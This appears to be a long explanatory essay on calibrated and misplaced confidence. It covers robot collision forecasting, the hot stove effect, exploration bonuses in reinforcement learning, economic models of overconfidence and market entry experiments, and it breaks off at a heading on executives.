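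Early versions of these robots had to move slowly because updating the forecasts took too long. A person and a robot approaching each other at walking pace can close 24 cm in a tenth of a second. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) sped up the calculation by using a graphics processor to simulate 8,192 possible futures in parallel. A ten-step forecast for one person took 0.008 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for a basic program on an ordinary processor. The new method was also about 29 times as fast as an optimised program on that ordinary processor.

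Lu and colleagues then tested a wheeled robot in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room. With five people to track, it updated its forecasts 11 times a second and moved at an average of 0.7 metres per second. In another test, with a different planner and forecasts for two people, it made 45 updates a second and reached a top speed of 1.1 metres per second.

With several people in the room, the forecasts at first covered most of the free floor, and the robot became too cautious. Lu and colleagues fixed this by assuming that anyone standing still wouldn't suddenly move fast. That gave the robot more room, but it would make the forecast too narrow if someone did suddenly run. In the five-person test, the robot kept to its previous path whenever it couldn't find a new one free of predicted collisions. A forecast that is too wide can therefore leave a robot following an outdated plan, which isn't necessarily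 safer than a new one.

The robot also had some near-misses, which Lu and colleagues blame on errors in tracking people and on people not behaving as the model predicted. People also changed course in response to the robot, which made them harder to predict. The planner heavily penalised only points where the chance of a collision was at least 10%, a much looser limit than the 1% in the quadcopter study. Faster updates let a robot correct its forecasts sooner, but they don't determine how much risk it should accept.

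A robot can also avoid freezing by being strictest about the immediate future. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a planner that requires the highest confidence for the next step and accepts lower confidence for steps further ahead. The robot can set off even if it can't yet rule out a later collision, because it will have a better forecast by the time it gets there. This works only if it can still stop or turn when the new forecast arrives, so a car on an icy road has to be strict about steps much further ahead.

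## How bold and timid plans shape what an agent learns

Experience can justify longer plans and smaller margins for error, but the plans an agent chooses determine what experience it gets. If it overrates a plan and tries it, the results will usually expose the mistake, but if it avoids a plan it underrates, it gets no results to correct it and the mistake can last indefinitely.

### The hot stove effect

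Mark Twain wrote that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. The hot stove effect is named after this story. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) offered the effect as an explanation of why people and organisations seem averse to risk and resistant to change. They argued that these tendencies, usually attributed to character, can come from learning itself, because an agent that repeats what worked and drops what didn't will reject some good options after a bad start.

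Suppose a new flavour would earn the stand owner 1 more per day than the old one on average, with normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2. On the first day, the new flavour has a 31% chance of doing worse than the old one. If she drops it after one bad day, she never finds out that it was better. Among many owners in her position, those who drop it saw it earn about 1.3 less than the old one, on average, and if they take that at face value, they go on believing it. Those who continue eventually learn that it earns 1 more per day. Averaged across all owners, the belief is then that the new flavour earns about 0.3 more per day.

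More data doesn't necessarily help. If the owner keeps the flavour only as long as its average so far is above zero, the chance that she eventually drops it rises to 47%, because every day is another opportunity to drop it. The same rule works well for a flavour worth −1, which she is certain to drop eventually, after about two days on average.

She could commit to a five-day trial, which would reduce the chance of dropping the good flavour to 13%, but she would then sell the bad one for five days too. She could also use shrinkage, which pulls her estimate towards the average for new flavours. If that average is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1, she should move her estimate only a fifth of the way from 0.5 towards the first day's result. She would then drop the good flavour only after a result below −2, which happens 7% of the time.

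The effect can occur even if the agent still chooses an option sometimes. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extended the theory to agents that choose an option less often when they think it is worse. An owner who sells the new flavour one day a week instead of five takes five times as long to discover that she underrated it.

Denrell has also used the effect to explain prejudice against outsiders. People can avoid a stranger who made a bad first impression, but they have to keep seeing their colleagues, so they are more likely to correct a bad impression of a colleague.

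Rejecting a plan can also leave an agent less able to judge the next one. *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior* (Meyer and Zwiebel, 2007) models a decision-maker who faces a series of related opportunities. Each one it accepts makes its information more precise, while a rejection resets its information to a baseline level.

### Trying a plan in order to learn

An agent that can repeat a plan may have reason to try it even if it expects to lose the first time. Suppose a flavour is equally likely to gain $100 a week or lose $200 a week, and one week is enough to tell which. The owner would lose $50 on average in the first week, so she shouldn't try the flavour if only one week of the season remains. But if ten weeks remain, she can drop it after the first week if it loses money, so she has an even chance of gaining $1,000 or losing $200, an average gain of $400.

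With these numbers, a trial is worthwhile if more than two weeks remain. An underconfident owner who gives the flavour a 10% chance would need more than 18 weeks, so she wouldn't try it in a ten-week season. An overconfident owner who gives it a 90% chance would try it even in the last week, when a trial loses $50 on average. In a ten-week season, her overconfidence does no harm as long as she drops the flavour after a bad week.

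An agent can also learn more from a bolder action. In the earlier leaflet example, each pack brought in either 5 or 15 customers. The difference in total customers between these two cases is 20 if the owner hands out two packs and 80 if she hands out eight. If the weather adds or removes 30 customers at random, she would learn little from handing out two packs, but with eight she could usually tell whether each pack brings in 5 customers or 15.

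Wieland (2003), in *Monetary Policy and Uncertainty about the Natural Unemployment Rate*, studied the motive to act boldly in order to learn, using a model of a central bank that doesn't know exactly how unemployment affects inflation. This uncertainty is a reason to change interest rates gently, but a larger change gives the bank better information for later decisions. In Wieland's model, the best policy was bolder than one that ignored the value of learning, but usually more cautious than one that ignored the uncertainty.

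The exceptions occurred when uncertainty was very high and inflation was close to its target. A cautious bank would hardly act in that situation, so it would learn very little. The best amount of experimentation was smaller when the public anticipated the bank's policy.

### Bonuses and penalties for uncertainty

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Some methods deliberately overrate actions they have rarely tried, while others deliberately underrate them. Upper-confidence-bound methods add a bonus to the average result so far:

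score = average result + s√(2 ln t / n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise, n is how many times the agent has tried the action, and t is how many rounds have passed. The agent takes the action with the highest score. An action's bonus shrinks each time the agent tries it and grows slowly when the agent doesn't.

This bonus counteracts the hot stove effect. If the new flavour's first result is −1.3, the agent goes back to the old flavour for one round and then tries the new one again. If the first result is −4, it waits eight rounds before trying again. It never abandons the new flavour permanently, but it waits longer and longer between attempts if the results stay bad.

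Methods that learn from a fixed dataset, such as a log of past driving, often subtract a penalty instead. A simple version is:

score = average result − c × s/√n

The number c sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose a dataset covers one action worth 1, tried a hundred times, and twenty actions worth 0, each tried once. The noise again has a standard deviation of 2. An agent that picks the action with the highest average almost always picks a worthless one whose single trial happened to go well, which is an example of the optimizer's curse. With c set to 2, the agent picks the good action about 80% of the time.

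The two kinds of method differ because their mistakes have different consequences. An agent that can keep gathering data soon discovers that it has overrated an action, because it tries that action. It may never try an action it has underrated, so a bonus for uncertain actions helps. An agent that must commit to a policy using only old data can't test its favourite action first, so overrating is the greater danger.

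The agent also has to survive its mistakes. A drone can learn about steep dives by trying them, but it stops learning if it crashes. It should practise in a simulator or at a safe height before giving untested dives a bonus.

A lack of new data doesn't by itself justify a penalty. Shrinkage and a penalty both protect the agent from being misled by lucky results, but a penalty lowers every estimate, while shrinkage raises those that are probably too low. Shrinkage is the better correction if the agent knows how much actions of this kind vary and cares only about its average result. A penalty makes more sense when the agent doesn't know how much they vary or when a bad choice would be disastrous.

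Theoretical results support both sides. Ying Jin, Zhuoran Yang and Zhaoran Wang proved in 2021 that a method with a penalty can find a good policy if the dataset covers the actions that policy would take, even if it has little data on the rest. In the same year, Chenjun Xiao and colleagues studied repeated choices among a few actions. They found that methods with a bonus, a penalty or neither were about equally good by the usual worst-case standard, and that no method was best in every environment. The penalty did better by another standard, which accounts for how hard it is to predict the best achievable result in each environment.

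*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* gives evidence that an agent can do without the penalty for uncertainty. Its method trains an agent on many models that fit the data, so that the agent learns to adjust once it sees which model is closest to the truth. On standard tests, it generally matched or beat leading methods that use the penalty. The agent must be able to observe and adapt while it acts, so the method offers less protection when the first mistake is fatal.

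### When effort changes how much results reveal

Even an agent that never gives up on a plan can learn faster from some attempts than from others. In *Rationally misplaced confidence* (Lemoine, 2024), people learn about their ability from their results, each of which equals effort times ability, plus luck. People who think they are more able try harder, because they expect effort to improve their results more.

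Dividing a result by the effort behind it gives a noisy measurement of ability. If luck doesn't depend on effort, trying harder makes this measurement more precise, because luck then accounts for less of the result. A rational learner moves her estimate towards each new measurement by a fraction w:

w = precision of measurement / (precision of measurement + precision of current belief)

precision of measurement = effort² / variance of luck

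Suppose two salespeople both have an ability of 10. After a lucky month, one believes hers is 12 and puts in an effort of 1.2. The other had an unlucky month, believes his is 8 and puts in 0.8. Their beliefs and luck both have a variance of 4. She gives the next month's result a weight w of 0.59, so after an average month her estimate falls to 10.8. He gives it a weight of 0.39, so his estimate rises to 8.8. The average of their estimates has fallen from 10 to 9.8, although both reasoned correctly.

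The bias reverses if trying harder makes results much less predictable. For example, a salesperson who tries harder may go after bigger, riskier contracts. If the standard deviation of luck grows with the square of effort, the confident person learns more slowly, and the estimates become 11.2 and 9.2, which average 10.2. If it grows in proportion to effort, neither bias appears.

Lemoine simulated a million people with the same ability, whose initial estimates of it were correct but uncertain. When luck did not depend on effort, they became underconfident on average, most severely in period 4. The bias was still 78% of its peak in period 10 and 12% in period 100.

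People in the model can't correct this bias because they don't know whether their luck so far has been good or bad. Lemoine also shows that the bias doesn't arise on average if people's initial uncertainty matches how much ability varies in the population. If ability varies more than they expect, the bias can at first go the other way. A researcher therefore needs to know both what people initially believed and how effort affects luck to predict the bias's direction.

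Lemoine cites a study in which long-haul truckers overestimated how many miles they would drive and were slow to learn otherwise. The model could explain this if trying harder makes a trucker's mileage less predictable, but the study didn't measure effort.

A manager could use the same mechanism to make employees more confident without lying to them. She would give vaguer feedback after high effort and detailed feedback after low effort, which helps unlucky employees see that they were unlucky. Even employees who know this rule can do no better than to learn from the feedback they get.

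In one version of the model, a person can also become so pessimistic that she stops trying. She then learns nothing more about her ability, so her pessimism is permanent.

### Blaming the wrong cause

Lemoine's learners eventually reach the truth, but the agent in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) moves away from it. This agent overestimates its own ability and is certain of that estimate, so when results disappoint, it can only conclude that something else is worse than it thought.

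Suppose a manager and her colleague both have an ability of 50, and she has to choose how much to delegate, on a scale where the best level equals the colleague's ability. In a simple version of the model, their output is:

her ability + colleague's ability − 0.6 × (distance from the best level)

She starts by delegating 50, and output averages 100. She expected 110, because she is sure that her own ability is 60. After many such results, she concludes that her colleague's ability is about 44. She cuts delegation to 44, which lowers output to about 96, again less than she expected. She then lowers her estimate of his ability to 39 and delegates even less.

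This continues until she rates him at 25 and output is 85. Her predictions are then correct on average, because 60 plus 25 is 85. If she hadn't been able to change how much she delegated, she would have stopped at 44, and output would have stayed at 100.

| Her belief about her own ability (really 50) | Final belief about the colleague (really 50) | Final output |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 56 | 96 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 |
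| 60 | 25 | 85 |

Underconfidence does much less harm here. A manager who rates herself at 40 is pleasantly surprised by the output of 100, credits her colleague and delegates too much. Output then falls short of her new expectations, so she lowers her opinion of him again. Heidhues and colleagues prove that in this kind of model the loss from underconfidence is never larger than the error in the agent's self-assessment, while the loss from overconfidence can be many times larger.

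The agent also ends up further from the truth when mistakes reduce output more. If the 0.6 in the formula were 0.8, the overconfident manager would end up rating her colleague at 0, and output would fall to 60. Delegating too little would lower output more, and she would blame him for that loss as well.

Overconfidence can even make her quit too soon. If another project were worth 90, she would eventually abandon this one, even though it could produce 100.

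Once her beliefs have settled, nothing in her results reveals the error. If she delegated 50 again, she would expect 70 and get 100. No single estimate of her colleague could explain both that 100 and the 85 she gets now, so trying both levels repeatedly would show that something in her model was wrong. But she doesn't delegate 50 again, because she expects to lose 15 each time she does.

The spiral also depends on what the agent is deciding. If the manager only had to choose how many hours the team should work, and the right number depended on the team's total ability, she would choose correctly. She would overrate herself and underrate her colleague by the same amount, so the two errors would cancel out.

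This result depends mainly on the assumption that she never questions her own ability. Heidhues and colleagues defend the assumption by citing psychologists who find that people strongly resist lowering their opinion of themselves. They also show that a biased record of one's own contributions can have the same effect as a fixed belief. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* reports that people in a laboratory did form increasingly mistaken beliefs in this way, and that letting them experiment sometimes made matters worse.

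### Anxious underconfidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI risk, argued in 2017 that many people avoid any plan that might fail, because they fear failure far more than its consequences justify. He called this anxious underconfidence. One person he advised was training to be a nurse instead of a physicist, despite liking physics, because success as a nurse seemed certain. Another wanted to spend three months preparing before applying for programming jobs, even though one interview would have shown whether the preparation was needed.

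Yudkowsky thinks people who can't remember failing in the past six months are probably attempting things that are too easy. That is often a reasonable inference. Suppose someone's possible plans have chances of success spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and each is worth attempting if its chance is above 25%. If she attempts all of those, she will fail at about 38% of them, and she would succeed ten times in a row only about 1% of the time. But if failure does so much harm that a plan is worth attempting only when its chance is above 95%, as might be true for a surgeon, she would succeed ten times in a row 78% of the time.

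He also argues that the outside view can serve as an excuse. Someone who attempts only what people like her usually achieve can defend herself if she fails, whereas failing at something more ambitious makes her look foolish. He thinks the sign of a real problem is that she doesn't test her pessimism even when a test would take little effort and failing it would do little harm. The hot stove effect strengthens this argument, because she can't learn that her pessimism is wrong if she never tests it.

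Yudkowsky's evidence that underconfidence is common is the weakest part of his case. He reports that about 90% of his recent advice in person has been to be less underconfident, and 10% to be less overconfident. But the people who ask for his advice aren't typical. The blog review *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), which shares its title with his book, notes that below-average people rarely seem to be drawn to his writings. His readers may well underrate themselves while most people don't. Yudkowsky accepts that people warned about a bias often overcorrect, and are bad at telling when they have.

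The strongest reply is that someone can accept the outside view and still be bold. *In defence of epistemic modesty* separates what a person would believe on her own from what she believes after allowing for other people's views. The would-be physicist might give herself a 50% chance on her own reasoning and 30% after looking at how similar students fared. If trying is worthwhile above 25%, she should try either way. An exaggerated fear of embarrassment may stop her by raising her threshold to 60% or 70%. In that case, she should correct the weight she gives to failure, not her forecast.

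Yudkowsky's advice to run a small test still holds despite this reply, but it helps less with plans that can't be tried on a small scale. The student could learn from an introductory course whether she can handle first-year physics, but not whether she would get a research job ten years later. The record of similar students may be the best evidence she can get about that before she has to choose.

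## When confidence itself changes the chance of success

A student who expects to become a physicist may study harder and stay calmer in exams than one who doubts it, so her confidence may raise her chance of success. William James made a similar claim about a hiker who has to leap across a crevasse. He thought she would be more likely to clear it if she believed she could, and that doubt might make her falter in the run-up and fall.

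If James is right, she can't work out her chance first and then adopt the matching level of confidence, because the chance depends on the confidence. Let c be her confidence and p(c) her real chance of success at that level, and suppose that:

p(c) = 0.3 + 0.5c

The hiker is calibrated only at 60% confidence, where her chance of survival, p(c), equals her confidence, c. At 30% confidence she has a 45% chance, so she is underconfident. At 90% confidence she has a 75% chance, so she is overconfident by 15 percentage points but more likely to survive than she would be if calibrated.

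Experience would erode this advantage. If she made many such leaps and kept resetting her confidence to her latest success rate, her confidence would fall from 90% to 75%, then to 67.5%, and eventually to about 60%. If an underconfident hiker did the same, her confidence would rise towards 60%.

When the chance of success rises more steeply with confidence, more than one level of confidence can be calibrated. Suppose a hiker leaping a gap has a 20% chance of making it if she is less than 50% confident, because she slows down before the edge, and an 80% chance if she is more confident, because she runs at full speed. Confidence of 20% and confidence of 80% are then both calibrated, so calibration alone doesn't determine which she should hold. At 20%, she isn't underconfident by the usual measure, and her record of leaps would match her forecast, but she would be much better off at 80%.

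Confidence that improves performance can still lead an agent to stake too much. Suppose a plan pays even odds, the first formula gives its chance of success, and the agent stakes the Kelly fraction. The table compares basing the stake on the agent's confidence with basing it on the plan's real chance of success.

| Confidence | Real chance | Stake based on confidence | Log growth per bet | Log growth if it stakes on the real chance |
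|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 0% | 0 | 0.005 |
| 60% | 60% | 20% | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 80% | 70% | 60% | 0.054 | 0.082 |
| 90% | 75% | 80% | 0.038 | 0.131 |
| 95% | 77.5% | 90% | −0.021 | 0.160 |

Moderate overconfidence works better than calibration here, but above about 92% confidence, the harm from staking too much outweighs the benefit of performing better. The agent would do best if it could choose its stake realistically and then carry out the plan with confidence.

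### Forgetting failures

Compte and Postlewaite (2004), in *Confidence-Enhanced Performance*, describe a lawyer who argues better when he feels confident. His confidence depends on how often he remembers winning. When he loses, he sometimes blames unusual circumstances, such as an unsympathetic jury, and leaves the case out of his mental record. If he wins a share p of his cases and forgets a share γ of his losses, the success rate he remembers is:

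p / (p + (1 − γ)(1 − p))

If a lawyer's chance of winning follows the hiker's formula and he forgets none of his cases, his confidence stabilizes at 60%. If he forgets about a fifth of his losses, it stabilizes at 70%, and he wins 65% of his cases. To stay 90% confident, he would have to forget two-thirds of his losses.

Suppose a win is worth $1,000, and taking a case means giving up other work worth between $0 and $1,000, with every amount equally likely. The calibrated lawyer gains an average of $180 per case offered. The lawyer with 70% confidence gains $30 more by winning more of the cases he would have taken anyway. His optimism also leads him to take extra cases. Those that are worthwhile because he performs better add $1.25, and those he should still have declined cost him $1.25, so his total average gain is $210.

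Compte and Postlewaite prove that some optimism helps in their model whenever confidence improves performance. The cases that a slightly optimistic lawyer wrongly accepts nearly break even, while his performance improves in every case he takes. But the benefit may be small. If his chance of winning were 0.54 + 0.1c, where c is his confidence, the calibrated confidence level would still be 60%, and the best level would be 67.5%. That would raise his average gain only from $180 to $182, and with confidence above 75% he would do worse than a calibrated lawyer.

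The lawyer doesn't choose to fool himself, and he doesn't know how much he forgets. Compte and Postlewaite think this lack of awareness is most plausible when results are ambiguous. A speaker can interpret a quiet audience in several ways, but someone who sets his watch ahead to avoid being late soon learns to correct for it.

As evidence that feelings affect performance, Compte and Postlewaite cite an experiment in which Dutch volunteers watched either highlights of their football team's 1988 European Championship victory or film of an execution. Those who watched the football reacted faster in a later test. The experiment shows an effect of mood, not of confidence in the task, and Compte and Postlewaite acknowledge that only about half of the studies they cite support their more specific assumption.

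### Making up for weak willpower or nerves

Confidence can also help by getting an agent to try at all. Bénabou and Tirole, in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), consider people who plan to work on a project but give too much weight to the effort when the time comes. Suppose a project takes effort equivalent to losing $30 and pays $100 later if it succeeds. It is worth doing if the chance of success is above 30%. But someone who gives immediate effort double weight will start only if she thinks her chance is above 60%.

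If her real chance is 50% and she knows it, she skips the work and misses an average gain of $20. If she believes it is 65%, she does the work and gains that $20 on average. If her real chance is 20%, the same belief would lead her to do the work and lose $10 on average. Overconfidence helps only when her real chance is between 30% and 60%, where her lack of willpower would otherwise stop her.

Such a person may reasonably avoid finding out how able she is. Suppose her chance of success is equally likely to be 50% or 90%. She estimates 70%, starts the project and gains $40 on average. If a test revealed her chance, she would start only if it was 90%, and her average gain would fall to $30. But if her chance is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, she estimates 50% and doesn't start. The test would then raise her average gain from $0 to $30, because she would start if it showed 90%.

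If she didn't give extra weight to immediate effort, free information could never hurt her in this model. Bénabou and Tirole also assume that people partly understand their own biases. A student who knows that she tends to forget criticism will trust her memories of praise less, even when they are accurate. This distrust limits how far she can fool herself, and it can make a habit of positive thinking do more harm than good.

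Anxiety can create a similar need for overconfidence. *Anxiety and Pro-cyclical Risk Taking with Bayesian Agents* (Eisenbach and Schmalz, 2015) describes an experiment in which people chose a dose in a simulated drug trial, where a larger dose paid more but made side effects more likely. They chose smaller doses when they expected to take the drug immediately than when they expected to take it the next day. A hiker might similarly decide at breakfast to jump, then lose her nerve at the edge. In the paper's model, underestimating the risk stops an anxious agent from backing out, but it also leads the agent to take some risks it should have refused.

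Employers can also use one bias to offset another. *Confidence and Organizations* (Espitia, 2024) describes a manager who dislikes giving low rewards to a subordinate who performs badly. The chief executive might prefer an overconfident manager, who treats signs of bad performance as stronger evidence than they are and so cuts rewards further. By the same reasoning, a power plant's director might want an underconfident risk manager if a calibrated one would relax precautions too much whenever the danger looked low.

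### Contests that a rival may not enter

Dominic Johnson and James Fowler published a model in 2011 in which overconfidence benefits individuals without improving anyone's performance. Two rivals can each claim a resource. If only one claims it, she gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger one wins. Each claims the resource if she thinks she is stronger, but she can only estimate her rival's strength. They found that overconfidence tends to spread through a population when the resource is valuable enough compared with the harm from a fight.

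Suppose the stand owner is considering a pitch worth $100. If a rival also claims it, a price war will cost each of them $40, and she has a 30% chance of winning. The rival will claim it half the time. Claiming the pitch gains her $45 on average, because half the time she gets it unopposed. If she claims a pitch only when she expects to win a fight, she would stay away if she judged her strength accurately, but go ahead if she thought she had a 60% chance of winning.

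If a price war cost each side $200, claiming the pitch would lose her $35 on average, and underconfidence would protect her by keeping her from claiming it. Overconfidence also becomes less useful as it spreads, because overconfident rivals contest more claims. If the rival always contested the pitch, she would lose $10 on average even if the price war cost her only $40.

Her overconfidence helps only because she follows a crude rule. An owner who knew she would probably lose a fight could still work out that claiming the pitch was worth $45. Similarly, the students in Bénabou and Tirole's model wouldn't need overconfidence if they had more willpower. Compte and Postlewaite's model instead rests on the testable premise that confidence improves performance directly, as James thought it would for the hiker.

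### What happens when researchers raise people's confidence

Confident people tend to succeed more often, but this may be because ability makes them both confident and successful. Researchers can separate the effect of confidence from that of ability by changing people's confidence at random. In *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015) gave people a short practice test. Regardless of how they had done, some were then told that they would probably get 70% of the answers right on the real test, and others 30%. In one experiment, 102 people guessed ages from photographs, and in another, 203 people solved maths problems. Other participants, who knew how the groups had been formed, predicted the scores.

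| Test | Scores the optimists and pessimists expected | Their actual scores | Scores that others predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing ages | 66% and 44% | 43% and 39% | 61% and 47% |
| Maths | 68% and 47% | 45% and 44% | 67% and 55% |

The feedback changed people's expectations by about 22 percentage points, but neither difference in actual scores was statistically significant. When the researchers repeated the maths experiment in person with students, the optimists scored 54.4% and the pessimists 54.0%.

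If the hiker's formula had applied, a 22-point difference in confidence would have produced an 11-point difference in scores. The experiments make an effect that large unlikely for these tasks, but they can't rule out the smaller effect in the lawyer's second formula, which would have produced a difference of about two points. Slight optimism might therefore still help a little.

In a third experiment that also measured persistence, Tenney and colleagues told some of 310 people that they had high skill and others that they had low skill, then asked them all to find the character Waldo in twelve crowded pictures. Those told they had high skill searched for 15.0 minutes on average and found him in 5.6 pictures. Those told they had low skill searched for 12.4 minutes and found him in 5.3. The difference in pictures solved was again not significant, so the more confident group searched about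 a fifth longer for little or no gain. Similarly, in an earlier study of 64 students, which Tenney and colleagues cite, students who received encouraging feedback completed more word problems but didn't get more of them right.

These were short tests with little at stake, so they don't show how confidence affects someone frightened at the edge of a crevasse. Everyone also had to take the test, so the results don't show whether confidence gets people to attempt something, which may be where it matters most. Tenney and colleagues say it would be "reckless" to assume that optimism never helps, and suggest that it may help more where success depends on effort alone.

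Confidence can also reduce effort. In 2002, Jeffrey Vancouver and colleagues tested this with 87 students playing a logic game. They raised self-efficacy (belief in one's ability to do a task) in 43 of the students, who then did worse in the next game. In a second study, the researchers traced the problem to overconfidence, which made players more likely to make logical errors. Work that Vancouver and others published in 2008 suggests that confidence makes people more likely to take on a task, but that once they have accepted it, more confident people put less effort into it.

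A student's chance of passing an exam may therefore fall as her confidence rises, as in p(c) = 0.9 − 0.5c. She is again calibrated only at 60% confidence. At 90% confidence she studies too little and has a 45% chance of passing. At 30% she overprepares and has a 75% chance. Underconfidence raises her chance of success, provided it doesn't stop her from taking the exam. Bénabou and Tirole use a similar idea to explain why some people play down their past successes, particularly when they need only pass and might otherwise make too little effort.

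### May an agent believe against the evidence?

Philosophers disagree about whether it can be rational to hold a belief because it would help an agent succeed. Evidentialists such as the mathematician William Clifford, whom James criticised, say that an agent should believe only what the evidence supports. A useful belief may be worth having, but its usefulness doesn't make it more likely to be true. If someone offered the hiker $1,000 to believe that the crevasse was narrow, the offer would give her a reason to want that belief but no evidence for it.

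An evidentialist can accept part of James's argument. When 20% and 80% are both calibrated, a hiker who adopts 80% confidence has an 80% chance of success, so the facts will support her belief once she holds it. The evidentialist and James disagree about cases like the first formula, where a hiker with 90% confidence has only a 75% chance. Her confidence helps her, but it is still higher than the evidence supports, even counting that benefit.

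Berislav Marušić argued in a 2015 book that making a promise or resolution is different from predicting what you will do. Suppose a smoker promises her partner that she will quit, but only one in five people with her history who make this promise succeed. If she believes she will probably fail, her promise seems insincere. Marušić thinks she can rationally believe she will quit, because quitting is up to her and she has good reasons to do it. An observer can only predict whether she will quit, but she has to decide, and if she merely predicted it, she would be avoiding that decision.

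The evidentialist replies that the other smokers decided to quit too, so the one-in-five figure already reflects such decisions. If the smoker is sure that she will quit, she may see no need to throw away her cigarettes or avoid friends who smoke, although these precautions could help her succeed. Marušić could answer that a serious decision to quit includes taking the precautions, but the smoker has to take the risk of relapse seriously to see why she needs them.

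His argument also applies only to what is up to the agent. The hiker can decide to run at full speed, but she can't decide that her legs will carry her across. Nor can a company that launches a product decide that customers will buy it.

In 2019, Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul defended a more limited departure from ordinary standards. They argue that grit, or perseverance towards a difficult goal, often requires staying confident despite setbacks that are real evidence against success. This can be rational because there is often more than one reasonable view of when evidence should change one's mind. A gritty person may demand more evidence than an impartial observer would before concluding that she will fail. Whether she should depends partly on the kind of setbacks she usually faces.

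Suppose a novelist is 80% sure that her book is good enough to publish. If it is, each publisher has a 10% chance of accepting it, independently of the others. If it isn't, none will accept it. After ten rejections she should still be 58% sure, so losing all hope would be an overreaction. After thirty she should be 14% sure. Morton and Paul's argument may justify her in staying confident somewhat longer than an observer would, but not in remaining 80% sure however many rejections arrive.

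Demanding more evidence only when the news is bad is dangerous. A novelist who readily accepts praise but waits for every criticism to be confirmed repeatedly will become overconfident, like the lawyer who forgets his losses. She could avoid this by deciding before she submits the book how many rejections would make her reconsider, and by treating encouraging signs as cautiously as discouraging ones.

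### Committing fully without an inflated forecast

An agent may not need to expect success to commit to a plan. The philosopher Donald Davidson described a man trying to make ten legible carbon copies as he writes. The man doubts that all ten will come out, but he fully intends to make them and presses as hard as he can. Similarly, the hiker with a 20% chance of making the jump can be certain that jumping is right and take a full run-up.

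Krueger and Heck think the hiker should stop thinking about her confidence once she has decided to jump. She should plan her run-up, choose which rocks to step on, control her breathing and then concentrate on the jump. In their view, attention to the task helps her, and thinking about how confident she feels is as distracting as any other irrelevant thought.

The student with weak willpower could use a commitment device instead of a false belief. When her real chance of success is 50%, she is not quite willing to work, but she would do the work if she had agreed to pay a friend $6 immediately for not starting. The same penalty wouldn't make her start a project with a 20% chance, which she should avoid. If she instead falsely believed her chance was 65%, she would start either project.

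People seem to recognise that deciding and acting call for different levels of confidence. Tenney and colleagues asked 80 people how confident someone should be about a plan, such as a business investment, given its true chance of success. For someone who needed motivation to work hard, participants recommended believing in a chance about 8 percentage points higher than the true one. For someone who had important decisions to make based on the chance, they recommended only about 2 points higher, which wasn't significantly different from the true chance.

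However, maintaining both attitudes can be hard. If the hiker's legs shake because she knows she has a 20% chance, deciding to ignore the number may not steady them. Compte and Postlewaite note that a lawyer who corrected his forecast for forgotten losses might start remembering those losses and perform worse as a result. For agents like these, an accurate forecast does reduce the chance of success. They may do better to let someone else estimate the odds and set the stake, so they can concentrate on carrying out the plan.

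## What misplaced confidence costs people and organisations

Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely change people's confidence at random. Instead, they have to find people who seem overconfident, observe what they do, and rule out other explanations, such as inside knowledge or a taste for risk. The reliability of a study of real companies or investors therefore depends largely on how the researchers measured confidence.

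### Entering a crowded market

Many new businesses soon fail. Their founders may have been overconfident, but they may also have knowingly accepted poor odds, or planned to make a quick profit and leave. Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tried to separate overconfidence from these other explanations in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999).

In each round of the game, players decided at the same time whether to enter a market with room for two, four, six or eight of them. The best-ranked entrants, up to that number, shared $50, and the rest each lost $10. In half of the rounds the ranking was random, and in the other half it depended on each player's score on puzzles or a quiz about sport and current events. Players learned their ranks only at the end.

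The same people played both kinds of round, so a taste for risk should have affected both equally. Entrants made an average combined profit of $16.87 a round when chance set the ranking, and an average combined loss of $1.56 when skill did. Each surplus entrant lowered the total by $10, so nearly two more people entered per round when they were betting on their own skill.

The effect was larger when the invitation had told players that their pay would depend on skill. The difference in profit was then about $27, or nearly three extra entrants, compared with about $9, or one extra entrant, otherwise. People who thought they were good at trivia had signed up, and they seem to have forgotten that everyone else had signed up for the same reason. Camerer and Lovallo called this reference group neglect. The stand owner would make the same mistake if she took a pitch at an ice-cream festival because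 she makes better ice cream than most people.

Players also forecast how many people would enter. Suppose someone expects ten entrants in a market with room for four. The four winners would share $50 and the other six would lose $10 each, so the average entrant would lose $1. If she enters anyway to make money, she must think she is better than average. Camerer and Lovallo concluded from the forecasts that most of the extra entry came from overconfidence, not from underestimating the number of competitors.

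Grieco and Hogarth proposed a different explanation, that people prefer uncertain bets on subjects they feel they know. A football fan may prefer betting on a match to betting on a coin toss, even if she thinks her chances are the same. Their experiment supported this explanation. They found reference group neglect but no role for overconfidence. If they are right, comparing choices that depend on skill with choices that depend on chance doesn't fully separate confidence from this preference.

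A replication found a much smaller effect. Danková and Servátka repeated the game in New Zealand with 59 men and 59 women, because six of the eight original sessions had included only men (*Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, 2019). Total profit averaged $29.28 when chance set the ranking and $26.14 when skill did. The difference amounts to about a third of an extra entrant and wasn't statistically significant. When the invitation mentioned skill, women entered less often. They also did worse than the men on the sports quiz, so staying out was sensible. In a second experiment, which ranked players by how well they added numbers, skill had no effect on entry.

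Danková and Servátka concluded that the original finding doesn't hold for groups that include both men and women. But the presence of women doesn't seem to explain the different result, because betting on skill didn't raise entry significantly more among men than among women. The replication also took place in another country and used mazes instead of the original puzzles.

Other experiments suggest that whether too many or too few people enter a market depends on how hard it looks. Collins, in *Overconfidence*, describes a 2007 study by Don Moore and colleagues in which too many people entered industries that looked easy and too few entered those that looked difficult. Cain and colleagues found the same pattern when people chose between quizzes. This pattern has held up better than the claim that people enter too many markets in general. Someone making this error might open another café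 on a street full of them and ignore a difficult trade with few competitors.

### Executives who bet on their own company

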